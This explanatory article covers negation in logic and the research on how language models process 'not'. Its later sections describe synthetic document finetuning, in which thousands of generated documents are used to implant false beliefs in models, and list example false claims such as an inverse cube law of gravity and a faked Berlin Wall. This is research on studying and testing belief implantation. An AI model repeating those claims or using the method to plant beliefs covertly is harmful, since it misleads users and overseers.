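# Why language models learn claims that their training text calls false, and how people and symbolic systems handle negation

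## What negation asks of a reader, and how a language model learns

Every human language has negation, which lets a speaker reject a claim. A large language model is a program that learns by predicting what comes next in text, including denials, corrections, satire and fiction as well as plain statements. When researchers train a model on documents that state a claim and mark it as false, the model often answers afterwards as if the claim were true. Understanding why requires some logic, to distinguish what a sentence says from the act of asserting it, and some knowledge of how training works, because training doesn't make that distinction.

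### Five things a writer can do with a claim

Take an invented claim about an invented bridge: the Varn bridge opened in 1931. "Claim" here means what a sentence says is the case, apart from whether anyone asserts it. A writer can do at least five things with this one:

- assert it: "The Varn bridge opened in 1931."
- negate it within the sentence: "The Varn bridge did not open in 1931."
- label it false from outside: "The following statement is false. The Varn bridge opened in 1931."
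- attribute it to a source or a fiction: "According to the Varn Courier, the Varn bridge opened in 1931."
- retract it: "We reported that the Varn bridge opened in 1931. We withdraw that report."

Only the assertion commits the writer to the date, but four of the five sentences contain the same six words in the same order, and the fifth, the negated one, contains nearly all of them.

Denial and retraction are easily confused. Denying a claim means asserting that it is false, while retracting it means taking back an earlier commitment without necessarily making a new one. Suppose the newspaper learns that its reporter copied the date from a forged plaque. It has to withdraw the report, but the bridge may still have opened in 1931. A reader with no other evidence who is asked whether it opened that year should therefore answer "no" after a denial and "I don't know" after a retraction. Anyone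 who scores a model's answers has to know whether the training text contained a denial or a retraction.

### Content, assertion and the reach of "not"

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in his essay *Negation* (1919) that grasping a thought and judging it true are separate acts. He drew part of his evidence from questions. "Did the Varn bridge open in 1931?" has the same content as the answer "The Varn bridge opened in 1931", and a person must grasp that content before knowing whether to accept it. He also used a conditional: if a man accused of murder was in Rome when it happened, he did not do it. Someone can accept that without knowing where the accused was or who the murderer is. Frege counted three thoughts in that sentence (the whole and its two parts) but only one judgment. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held much the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's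 entry *Assertion* quotes him as saying that people can affirm, deny, doubt, wish or command the same proposition without changing it.

Frege argued that "not" belongs to the content of a claim, and rejected the idea that it marks an act of denying, opposite to affirming. "Not" also appears in clauses that nobody is asserting, such as the second half of the sentence about Rome, so logic needs a negative word inside the content in any case. Once it has that word, it doesn't need a separate act of denying, because to deny that the bridge opened in 1931 is to assert that it did not.

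Negation therefore needs a claim to negate. "I cannot negate what is not there", Frege wrote. A writer cannot tell a reader that the Varn bridge did not open in 1931 without referring to the bridge, the opening and the year. The writer can avoid repeating the words, but the denial still depends on their content. "That is false" works only if the reader can tell what "that" refers to. "It opened in 1934" rules out 1931 only given the further premise that a bridge opens once, and both dates could be wrong.

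The same encyclopedia's *Negation* (2015) describes negation in conversation as ordinarily a reply to a proposition that is already under discussion, or that the hearer can easily add to it, whereas affirmation is the standard way to introduce a proposition. A denial without that context can therefore introduce the proposition it rejects. For example, someone who has never heard of Varn and reads that its bridge did not open in 1931 learns that Varn has a bridge, and gets some reason to think that someone believed it opened that year.

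How much a negation rejects depends on its scope, meaning the stretch of content to which it applies. "All the guidebooks don't give 1931" can mean that none of them do or that some do not. Scope also decides what happens to the bridge itself. Most readers will take "The Varn bridge did not open in 1931" to leave the bridge standing and reject only the date. Bertrand Russell, writing in 1905 about the present king of France, held that such sentences have two readings. With V for "is the Varn bridge" and O for "opened in 1931", and leaving out the condition that there is only one such bridge, they are:

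∃x (Vx ∧ ¬Ox): there is a Varn bridge, and it did not open in 1931.

¬∃x (Vx ∧ Ox): there is no such thing as a Varn bridge that opened in 1931.

The bridge is invented, so the upper reading is false and the lower one is true. Frege held instead that both the sentence and its negation presuppose that the name refers to something, and that if it doesn't, neither makes an assertion. On either account, an ordinary negated sentence tends to leave its background assumptions in place, so a reader who is told that the date is wrong can still come to believe that the bridge exists.

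Scope is harder to determine when a separate label calls a text false, because grammar no longer settles it. In "did not open", the "not" is next to its verb, but "The following statement is false" is a sentence of its own, so the reader has to work out how much of the text it covers and keep it in mind for that long. A reader who sees "This article is satire" at the top of a page can't tell from the label whether the bridge, the river and the county council are all invented or only the scandal about the toll money.

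### Learning by prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces text by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. It learns facts because they help it predict the next token. For example, a model can better predict what follows "The square root of 4 is" if it has learned some arithmetic.

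Training scores the guesses. For a text made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

L = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

that is, the sum, over every token, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. Suppose that the model reads "The Varn bridge opened in", that "1931" is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.001. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it would add about 0.7. The training program works out how a small change in each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, would affect the loss, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss comes to the same thing as making the training text more probable.

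The formula has no term for whether a statement is asserted. In the labelled version of the example, "1931" adds to the sum the negative log of its probability after "The following statement is false. The Varn bridge opened in". The label adds tokens to predict and gives the model more context for predicting later ones, but it does not change the sign of any term.

Whether a label affects those later predictions depends on the network. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revise it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text, so the word "false" can change what the model computes at "1931" several tokens later. The feed-forward part of the layer works on one position at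 a time and has no direct access to the rest of the text, so what it adds to the vector at "bridge" depends on what attention has already brought there and on the weights learned in training.

Information in these models flows only from left to right, so a label can influence how the model predicts a claim's words only if it comes before the claim. The model has already made those predictions by the time a later label appears.

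### Weights and context

A model can therefore get information about the Varn bridge in two ways. A user can put the document in the prompt, so the model has it in context while answering. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this leaves the weights unchanged; only the model's temporary internal activity changes, and with it the answer. Alternatively, a developer can train the model on the document, which changes the weights. The document is then absent when someone later asks about the bridge, so a label in it can help only through whatever trace it left in the weights, whereas attention can draw directly on a label in the prompt.

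A model can use the same information very differently depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on sentences about fictional celebrities. For the celebrities under test, each training sentence gave the name first and the description after it ("Daphne Barrington", then the film she directed). The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name out of four. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model scored close to the maximum. After training on the sentences, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences.

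The size of the gap depends on the training text. When Lampinen and colleagues embedded the facts in a larger, coherent body of invented knowledge, the trained model managed some reversals. When they had a model write out the inferences beforehand and added those to the training text, training worked as well as prompting, and sometimes better. They tested reversals and syllogisms without false labels, so the study applies to the Varn bridge only by analogy. But it does show that a model may fail to draw a consequence from a page it was trained on, even if it draws that consequence easily when the page is in its prompt.

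Finetuning is training of this kind on a model that has already been through its main training. Research on false claims often uses a form called synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers have a language model write thousands of varied documents that all take the same claim for granted, and then finetune on those. For the Varn bridge, the documents might include a guidebook entry, a council minute and an engineer's obituary, none of which argues for 1931 or draws attention to it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with the prediction loss above. They also began each synthetic document with a short marker and left it out of the loss, so that the model read the marker but was not trained to produce it.

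### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, "belief" means a stable tendency to answer and reason as if a claim were true, and implies nothing about consciousness. This is close to what philosophers call dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Representationalists also require an internal state that stands for the claim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that applying the word to AI is controversial.

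The behavioural definition of belief is useful only if a model's answers are consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked about every case in 16 ways, from "give a probability" to "would you take this bet?". They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. These results support using the word "belief", but they concern judgments about material in the prompt and don't show that a model's answers about a fact learned in finetuning will be as consistent.

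Researchers test for a particular belief in four main ways. The simplest is to ask a direct question, such as "When did the Varn bridge open?" Even then, the result depends on the question's format. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses an experiment in which stating a false fact in the prompt was enough to produce fairly good scores on multiple-choice questions, but worse scores on free answers. The post counts the multiple-choice result as a false positive, because a sentence in the prompt does not give a model a belief in any meaningful sense.

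A question can also take the claim for granted, as in "Who cut the ribbon at the Varn bridge in 1931?" A model that answers may only be going along with the question, without believing the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the question presupposes the truth. If the real date were 1934, the question might be "Why did the opening slip to 1934?", and a model would have to contradict it to maintain that the bridge opened in 1931.

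Other questions require an inference from the claim without mentioning it, such as whether a lorry could have crossed the river at Varn in 1932. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), then asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs.

The last test is to challenge the model about the claim. Sutradhar and Roger ask the model whether it is sure, tell it that authoritative sources disagree, and count the belief as present only if the model still asserts it at the end. Slocum and colleagues use stronger challenges. In one test, they tell the model that its finetuning contained something false and ask what it actually believes. In another, they have a second model argue against it over four turns.

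These tests can give different results for the same claim. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. Models given a false claim only in the prompt did well on inference but often abandoned the claim when challenged. Saying that a model "believes" a claim is therefore usually shorthand for its results across several tests.

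The model may also be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, which makes it hard to tell a changed belief from a performance. Sutradhar and Roger address this by scoring an answer as a failure if the model names the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. By that standard, an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, believed a false fact in its prompt only 9% of the time on simple questions. When it went along with such a fact, it nearly always mentioned the source. But training can remove the mention without necessarily changing whatever produced it, and Sutradhar and Roger, who trained against such mentions, warn that doing so makes their measure harder to trust.

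Some researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as truth, from that activity. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may separate implanted claims from genuine knowledge because of some quirk in the synthetic documents, so the separation doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims.

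## How models process "not" in a prompt

A model is most likely to handle a negation correctly when the word "not" is in the prompt, because attention can then use the word directly. Researchers have tested models on such prompts since 2019 and have found that "not" nearly always changes what happens inside a model, but often by too little to change the answer.

### From BERT to instruction-tuned models

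The early tests used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, so it reads the text on both sides of a blank. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave it pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones. For example, it rated "A robin is not a bird" as more likely than "A robin is not a tree".

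BERT did respond to other short words. After "an" it nearly always proposed a word beginning with a vowel, so it completed both "A hammer is an" and "A hammer is not an" with "object". "An" helps more with prediction than "not" does, because it rules out most of the vocabulary, whereas almost anything can follow "A robin is not a". Ettinger suggested that a model trained only to predict words will rely on the most reliable cues, and may not learn the meaning of a word that seldom leads to a clear prediction.

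Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, adding "not" or a similar word to some 43,000 fill-in-the-blank facts and comparing each model's first answer with and without it. The larger of two BERT models completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". It gave Paris both as the city where Marcel Oopa died and as the city where he did not die. How often the two answers matched depended heavily on the type of fact, ranging from under 1% to 54% for the larger BERT and reaching 89% for one older model. A low match rate did not always mean success, since the answers about dates of birth were often nonsense.

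Negated sentences are rarer than affirmative ones in ordinary text, which might explain the failure. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of each. The text described 200 invented subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 70% of the subjects, it included every true sentence, both affirmative ("x is good") and negated ("x is not bad"). For the others, it included only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the model had to infer the missing sentences. Its accuracy was 90% on sentences it had seen and 20% on the missing ones, whether affirmative or negated.

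They then finetuned BERT on labelled sentences to sort true from false, and it scored 100% on new sentences. Choosing between two labels is easier than finding the right word, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the network could clearly learn how "good" and "not bad" are related from labelled examples. It had not learned this from predicting words, even with plenty of negated sentences to learn from.

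The same paper describes how mentioning a word can be enough to make BERT produce it, which matters for negation because a denial normally has to mention what it denies. When Kassner and Schütze put the word "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Plausible wrong words like this made the larger BERT miss more than half of the answers it had previously got right on most types of fact, and much of the effect remained when 20 neutral sentences separated the word from the sentence to be completed.

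Truong, Baldwin and colleagues found something similar in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), which tested models that read from left to right, as current chat models do. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured how often the most likely continuations came from a list of wrong answers, such as "medicine". The models became much more likely to produce the wrong answer when the prompt began with "An expectorant is a type of medicine", even though that sentence names the word to avoid.

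Larger models did worse on this test. The error score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for a model with 6 billion weights and 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because it penalises only the listed words, so a weak model can avoid a penalty by producing something irrelevant. Truong and colleagues saw this happen in a related test on antonyms.

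Training a model to follow instructions had mixed effects. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained this way, scored slightly worse than GPT-3 on the fill-in test, at 0.20. It did far better than GPT-3 on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another when either contains "not". With three possible verdicts, its accuracy was 64% against GPT-3's 27%, and it rose to 67% when the prompt included a note that the question required reasoning about negation. On another set, InstructGPT did worse, with 47% against GPT-3's 54%. Those questions depend on the fact that negation reverses some inferences. For example, a man who owns a dog owns an animal, but a man who doesn't own a dog may still own an animal. The researchers suspected that the model had learned the inference from "dog" to "animal" and also applied it under "not".

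Truong and colleagues could not tell whether InstructGPT had trained on similar exercises, and they warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well on some of their harder items. Since 2019, models have improved mainly at judging negated statements they are given. They still have trouble when they have to reject an answer they know and supply another.

### Performance in October 2026

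Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested how eight recent models handle negation. They took questions from six existing collections, covering facts, reasoning over supplied documents, and pictures, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" After discarding ungrammatical, ambiguous or distorted versions, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions, and they used about half of these in the final test.

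Each model answered the original and negated versions of a question separately. When a model had answered the original correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated version. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, from Meta. The two commercial models did no better than the best open one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Both commercial models did worst on questions about invented people and places, whose answers were in documents in the prompt. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 65% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 68%.

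When the models did change their answer, 87 to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city for the question about Spain, so the models seldom misunderstood what kind of answer was needed. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied from model to model. They also tended to give the same answer to many negated questions of the same type, and repetition was more common when that answer was also the original one.

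GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions and scored the answers as well as taking the test, which is not ideal. The scores still look reliable, because on a sample of answers from another model, its repetition labels matched the majority of three human annotators 98% of the time. It is less clear how far the results extend. Yoon and colleagues did not test either company's most capable models, and they do not report whether the commercial models could reason in writing before answering, which might have helped them catch the mistake.

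### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

The question has countless right answers, none of them useful. It also lacks an earlier claim for the "not" to reject, which a negation usually has. A person who saw the question in a pub quiz might assume the "not" was a misprint and write "Madrid". If models handle the question the same way, some of the repetitions come from correcting an apparent mistake rather than from failing to process "not".

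Yoon and colleagues told the judge to assess grammar and disregard naturalness, so the filtering did not remove this problem. The effect of confidence fits the misprint explanation too, since the surer a reader is of "Madrid", the more the "not" will look like a slip. A 2022 study by Gubelmann and Handschuh, cited by Truong and colleagues, also gives the objection some support. It found models sensitive to negation in carefully matched sentences and attributed their apparent failures largely to how the tasks supplied context.

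Ettinger ran a more direct test, with only 16 extra items. In negated sentences that people might really say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one every time, and the smaller BERT did so 87.5% of the time. In less natural sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", neither model ever did. Ettinger thought BERT's training data had probably just contained more sentences like the natural ones, and doubted that naturalness itself made the difference.

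Sometimes a model avoids the odd reading on its own. When Kassner and Schütze gave BERT sentences of the form "The capital of [place] is not ___", its top answers were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which complete the sentence more naturally than the name of another city would.

But oddness can't explain everything. One of the six collections uses unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" (he was a footballer). These are less odd than the question about Spain, yet both commercial models repeated themselves more often on them than on the simple factual questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 49% of the time on the unfinished statements and 34% on the questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna 56% and 45%.

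In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used even more ordinary prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The "not" contributes to the meaning, and nobody would take it for a misprint. They also used base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to work out what a user must have meant. These models still preferred a wrong answer, such as "frog", about half the time.

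Models therefore probably mishandle "not" less often in normal use than the figure of 37 to 71% suggests. Nobody knows how much less often, partly because Yoon and colleagues had people check the questions and score the answers but not answer the questions themselves. Models do also mishandle "not" in ordinary sentences.

### Two ways to compute "not", and a shortcut that competes with them

A model can complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up the effects of individual words. "Colosseum" makes Italian words more likely and "country" makes the names of countries more likely, so "Italy" becomes the most likely completion. This method does not work for negation. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" favours no particular answer and "amphibian" favours "frog", which is wrong. The model has to combine the two words to complete the sentence correctly.

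Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might process a phrase like "not an amphibian". In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. If it used only suppression, it would have no internal representation of "not an amphibian" as a whole. In construction, the model builds that representation, which itself raises the scores of dogs, horses and other non-amphibians.

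They studied six base models with roughly 7 billion weights each, using 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative prompt in each pair had "indeed" where the other had "not", and each pair came with two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog". The measurements use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Write ℓ(dog) for the logit of "dog" at the end of a prompt, and let

Δ = ℓ(dog) − ℓ(frog)

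A model gets the negated prompt right if Δ is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if Δ is higher with "not" than with "indeed", even if Δ stays below zero. Suppose Δ is −5 after "indeed" and −1 after "not". A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so "frog" is about 148 times as likely as "dog" after "indeed" and about 2.7 times as likely after "not". The model responds strongly to "not" but still gives the wrong answer, because "frog" remains more likely than "dog".

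This was the usual pattern. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last column shows accuracy on the negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
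| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The sensitivity scores make it unlikely that the accuracy near 50% came from guessing between the two candidates. The training history of OLMo-2 also makes guessing unlikely. Its developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, and these show that its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off. Zhou and colleagues infer that early in training the model developed a tendency to give the affirmative answer, and that this tendency competes with its ability to process "not".

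The researchers traced the habit to attention heads, several of which sit in each layer and draw on earlier text independently. To switch a head off, they let the last position in the prompt attend only to itself and to an empty marker at the start of the text. This is fairly mild, because the heads already put 64 to 80% of their attention on those two places. When the researchers switched off the heads in every layer from a chosen one to the end of the network, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. The best starting layer was always in the later half of the network, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by then, so the later heads were adding little to those prompts while pulling the answers to negated prompts back towards "frog".

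The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they used to measure the result. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong, so this shortcut can't account for all the errors.

They then traced how Llama and Mistral process "not" when the models handle it correctly. In Llama, the process starts in the first few layers, where attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not".

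Next, around layer 14, attention carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. Switching off attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Switching it off around layer 17 raised accuracy, because the shortcut heads are there. Switching it off in much later layers made little difference.

The researchers used the logit lens to find out what attention carries at layer 14. This method treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and lists the words it would favour. The list included "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Another language model then checked the ten most favoured words in each of nine middle layers, and for more than 80% of the prompts it found at least one word that fitted the negated phrase. Among the words that the same vectors pushed down, it found some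 related to the rejected concept for more than 30% of prompts, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods and rely more on construction. The comparison is rough, since many more words can count as evidence for "not a gas" than for "gas".

Finally, the feed-forward parts of roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the combined representation into specific answers. The evidence for this stage is weaker. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components for eight of them, including a component that favoured "Windows" when the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source.

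A study of a much smaller and older model also points to the middle of the network. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) compared 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and traced most of the effect of "not" to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Their results are hard to interpret beyond that. They scored it as a success when "not" made a target word more likely, but "not" should make the word less likely if it truthfully completes the affirmative sentence. Disabling the heads also moved the score in one direction on their own sentences and in the opposite direction on an outside dataset.

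These findings concern an explicit "not" or a close equivalent. Zhou and colleagues did not study words with built-in negation, such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody", and a model may handle those differently.

### A negation signal and a favourite alternative

Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of their open models, most closely at Gemma 3-12B, which was trained to follow instructions. To see how the model handles negation, they began with prompts on which it had successfully changed its answer.

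They used activation patching, which involves running the model on both versions of a prompt, copying a piece of internal activity from one run into the other, and measuring how far the answer shifts. They measured the shift in the balance between the original answer ("Madrid") and the model's answer under negation (such as "Paris"). A shift of 100% would mean that the copied activity accounted for the whole effect of "not".

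The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt accounted for only 1.3%. Information about the negation travelled mainly through the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of". It reached those words around layers 8 to 11 and the end of the prompt around layers 22 to 25.

The change that "not" makes to the vector at the end of the prompt is much the same for every question. Yoon and colleagues averaged this change over many questions and found that the individual changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. When they subtracted the average change, which they call the negation signal, Gemma went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. Since the signal hardly varies with the answer, it can't be what picks out Paris, so later layers have to do that.

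The evidence for a single signal is strong only for the two Gemma models examined. At the layer used for the comparison, subtracting the signal left the rate of original answers at about 20% in Llama 3.1-8B and raised it only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B.

In the later layers, the signal causes three changes. The attention heads that retrieve the original answer by attending to "Spain" now attend to it less. In one head, the share of attention on such words fell from 36% to 9% on prompts the model handled correctly. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Some neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers, raise the scores of particular cities.

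Yoon and colleagues tested these parts by resetting them to the values they had without "not". Resetting five heads and 256 neurons (out of some 350,000 in the later layers) moved the balance 35% of the way back to the original answer, while resetting random sets of the same size moved it 2%. The neurons promote alternatives, but much of their effect comes from making the original answer less likely. When the researchers doubled the change that "not" makes to the neurons, the probability of the original answer fell steeply, and the probability of the alternative also fell a little.

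The model's weak point is its choice of alternative, because the neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If Gemma favours Paris among capitals, Paris works as the alternative for a question about Spain, but a question about France needs another city and the neurons still favour Paris. This explains why, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, the models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they favoured most. In the accounts of human negation that Yoon and colleagues cite, people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. Gemma seems to make the original answer less likely and some habitual candidates more likely, without comparing the two.

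### Why confident answers resist "not"

On this account, "not" triggers a correction that competes with the support for the answer the model would otherwise give. The correction doesn't reliably grow with that support, so the better established an answer is, the more likely the model is to give it despite the "not".

When Gemma wrongly repeated its answer, the changes described above still occurred but were weaker. The head that reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% in the successful cases reduced it only from 38% to 17% in the failures. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the correction in about 600 failed cases. Blocking the retrieval heads fixed 5% of them, doubling the changes in the neurons fixed 41%, and doing both fixed 42%. In the other three models, doing both fixed between 33% and 46% of the failures.

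Yoon and colleagues showed that models repeat confident answers more often and that a stronger correction can prevent some repetitions, but not why confident answers are more resistant to correction. If the reason were that the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more in the failures than in the successes. The team did not find this in any of the four models, and in the smallest Gemma model the support was clearly weaker in the failures.

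They used the idea to design a training method anyway, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores, and exaggerates it more when the model was more confident. If x is the original prompt and x′ the negated one, the target scores are

target = logits(x) + β × [logits(x′) − logits(x)]

With β = 1, the target is what the model already produces for the negated prompt. Starting from 1, the method uses the smallest β at which some other answer beats the original one by a required margin. This margin is the original answer's lead over its nearest rival on the original prompt.

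Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so the targets must put "Paris" ahead by 4. Each unit of β subtracts 2 from "Madrid" and adds 1 to "Paris", so β must be 8/3, which gives targets of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 9, it would have needed a lead of only 1. The same change would have put it 2 ahead at β = 1, so the change would not have needed to be exaggerated.

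The model is then trained to match the target probabilities on negated prompts, with a heavy penalty for changing its answers to the original prompts. The method needs no list of correct alternatives because it amplifies a preference the model already has. It limits β for cases in which the change caused by "not" is too small to be effective.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B in this way on about 15,000 pairs of factual questions. On questions of that type, the model changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58% before the training. On the other five collections, which it had not trained on, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. At least 97% of the new answers were still of the right kind, and average performance on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

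The alternative training methods had worse side effects. Penalising the original answer when the prompt contained "not", or rewarding the model for preferring another answer, changed the answer at least 89% of the time, but roughly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Ordinary finetuning on sample alternatives kept the answers to the right kind but made them monotonous. On the factual questions, the most common answer within a question type rose from about 9% of answers to 92%. The model had learned a stock reply, and when that reply was the original answer, it repeated the original more often than before finetuning.

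ALiT reduced repetition in those difficult cases too, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT changed the answer 40% of the time when the original was the model's top answer and 67% of the time when it wasn't. They don't explain why both rates are well below the overall rates of 85% and 97%.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both teams found that "not" has a substantial effect inside models that then give the wrong answer. The effect reaches the end of the prompt through other words, and middle layers produce much of it. Both teams also found that models reduce support for the rejected answer and increase support for others.

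They disagree about which of these matters more and about what goes wrong. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model mostly builds a representation of the negated phrase and fails when separate heads in later layers override a correct result, so their remedy is to switch off those heads. According to Yoon and colleagues, the result is wrong from the start, because the correction can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude. They therefore strengthen the correction.

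When a model only narrowly favors a wrong answer, a researcher can reverse the result by weakening the support for that answer or by strengthening the opposition to it, so the success of either remedy doesn't show which was originally at fault. Each remedy also left many errors. A third of the negated prompts still produced wrong answers without the late attention heads, and more than half of Gemma 3-12B's failures remained after researchers strengthened the correction.

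Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Zhou and colleagues' prompts name the concept to avoid, such as "amphibian", so the model can combine it with "not" early and look for animals that fit. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve the answer before it can exclude it, and "not" weakens that retrieval in Gemma. Construction may therefore be the main method when the prompt names what to exclude, and suppression when it doesn't. The disagreement may also come from the models, since Zhou and colleagues used base models and Yoon and colleagues used models further trained to follow instructions. Running both kinds of prompt through the same model would separate the two explanations.

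## What happens when models are trained on text labelled false

A label in a training document can affect a model's later answers only by changing the model's weights. To test for this effect, researchers train on a claim with and without a label and compare the answers. They use synthetic document finetuning to teach a model a false claim reliably.

### Writing the documents and scoring the belief

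The process begins with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues include background, supporting reasoning and consequences because the claim alone leaves too many details unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the documents have to be consistent about whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. At about 500 tokens each, the 40,000 documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

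Slocum and colleagues took a poor set of training documents, with contradictions, vague wording and placeholders like "[Name Here]", and had a model revise it in different ways. Belief in the claim rose substantially when the revisions removed contradictions or stated the claim more directly, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but the model trained on paraphrases applied the claim much less in other contexts.

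The team tested 24 false claims in four groups:

- nine egregious claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall
- five subtle technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
- five false versions of events from before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends), such as that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022
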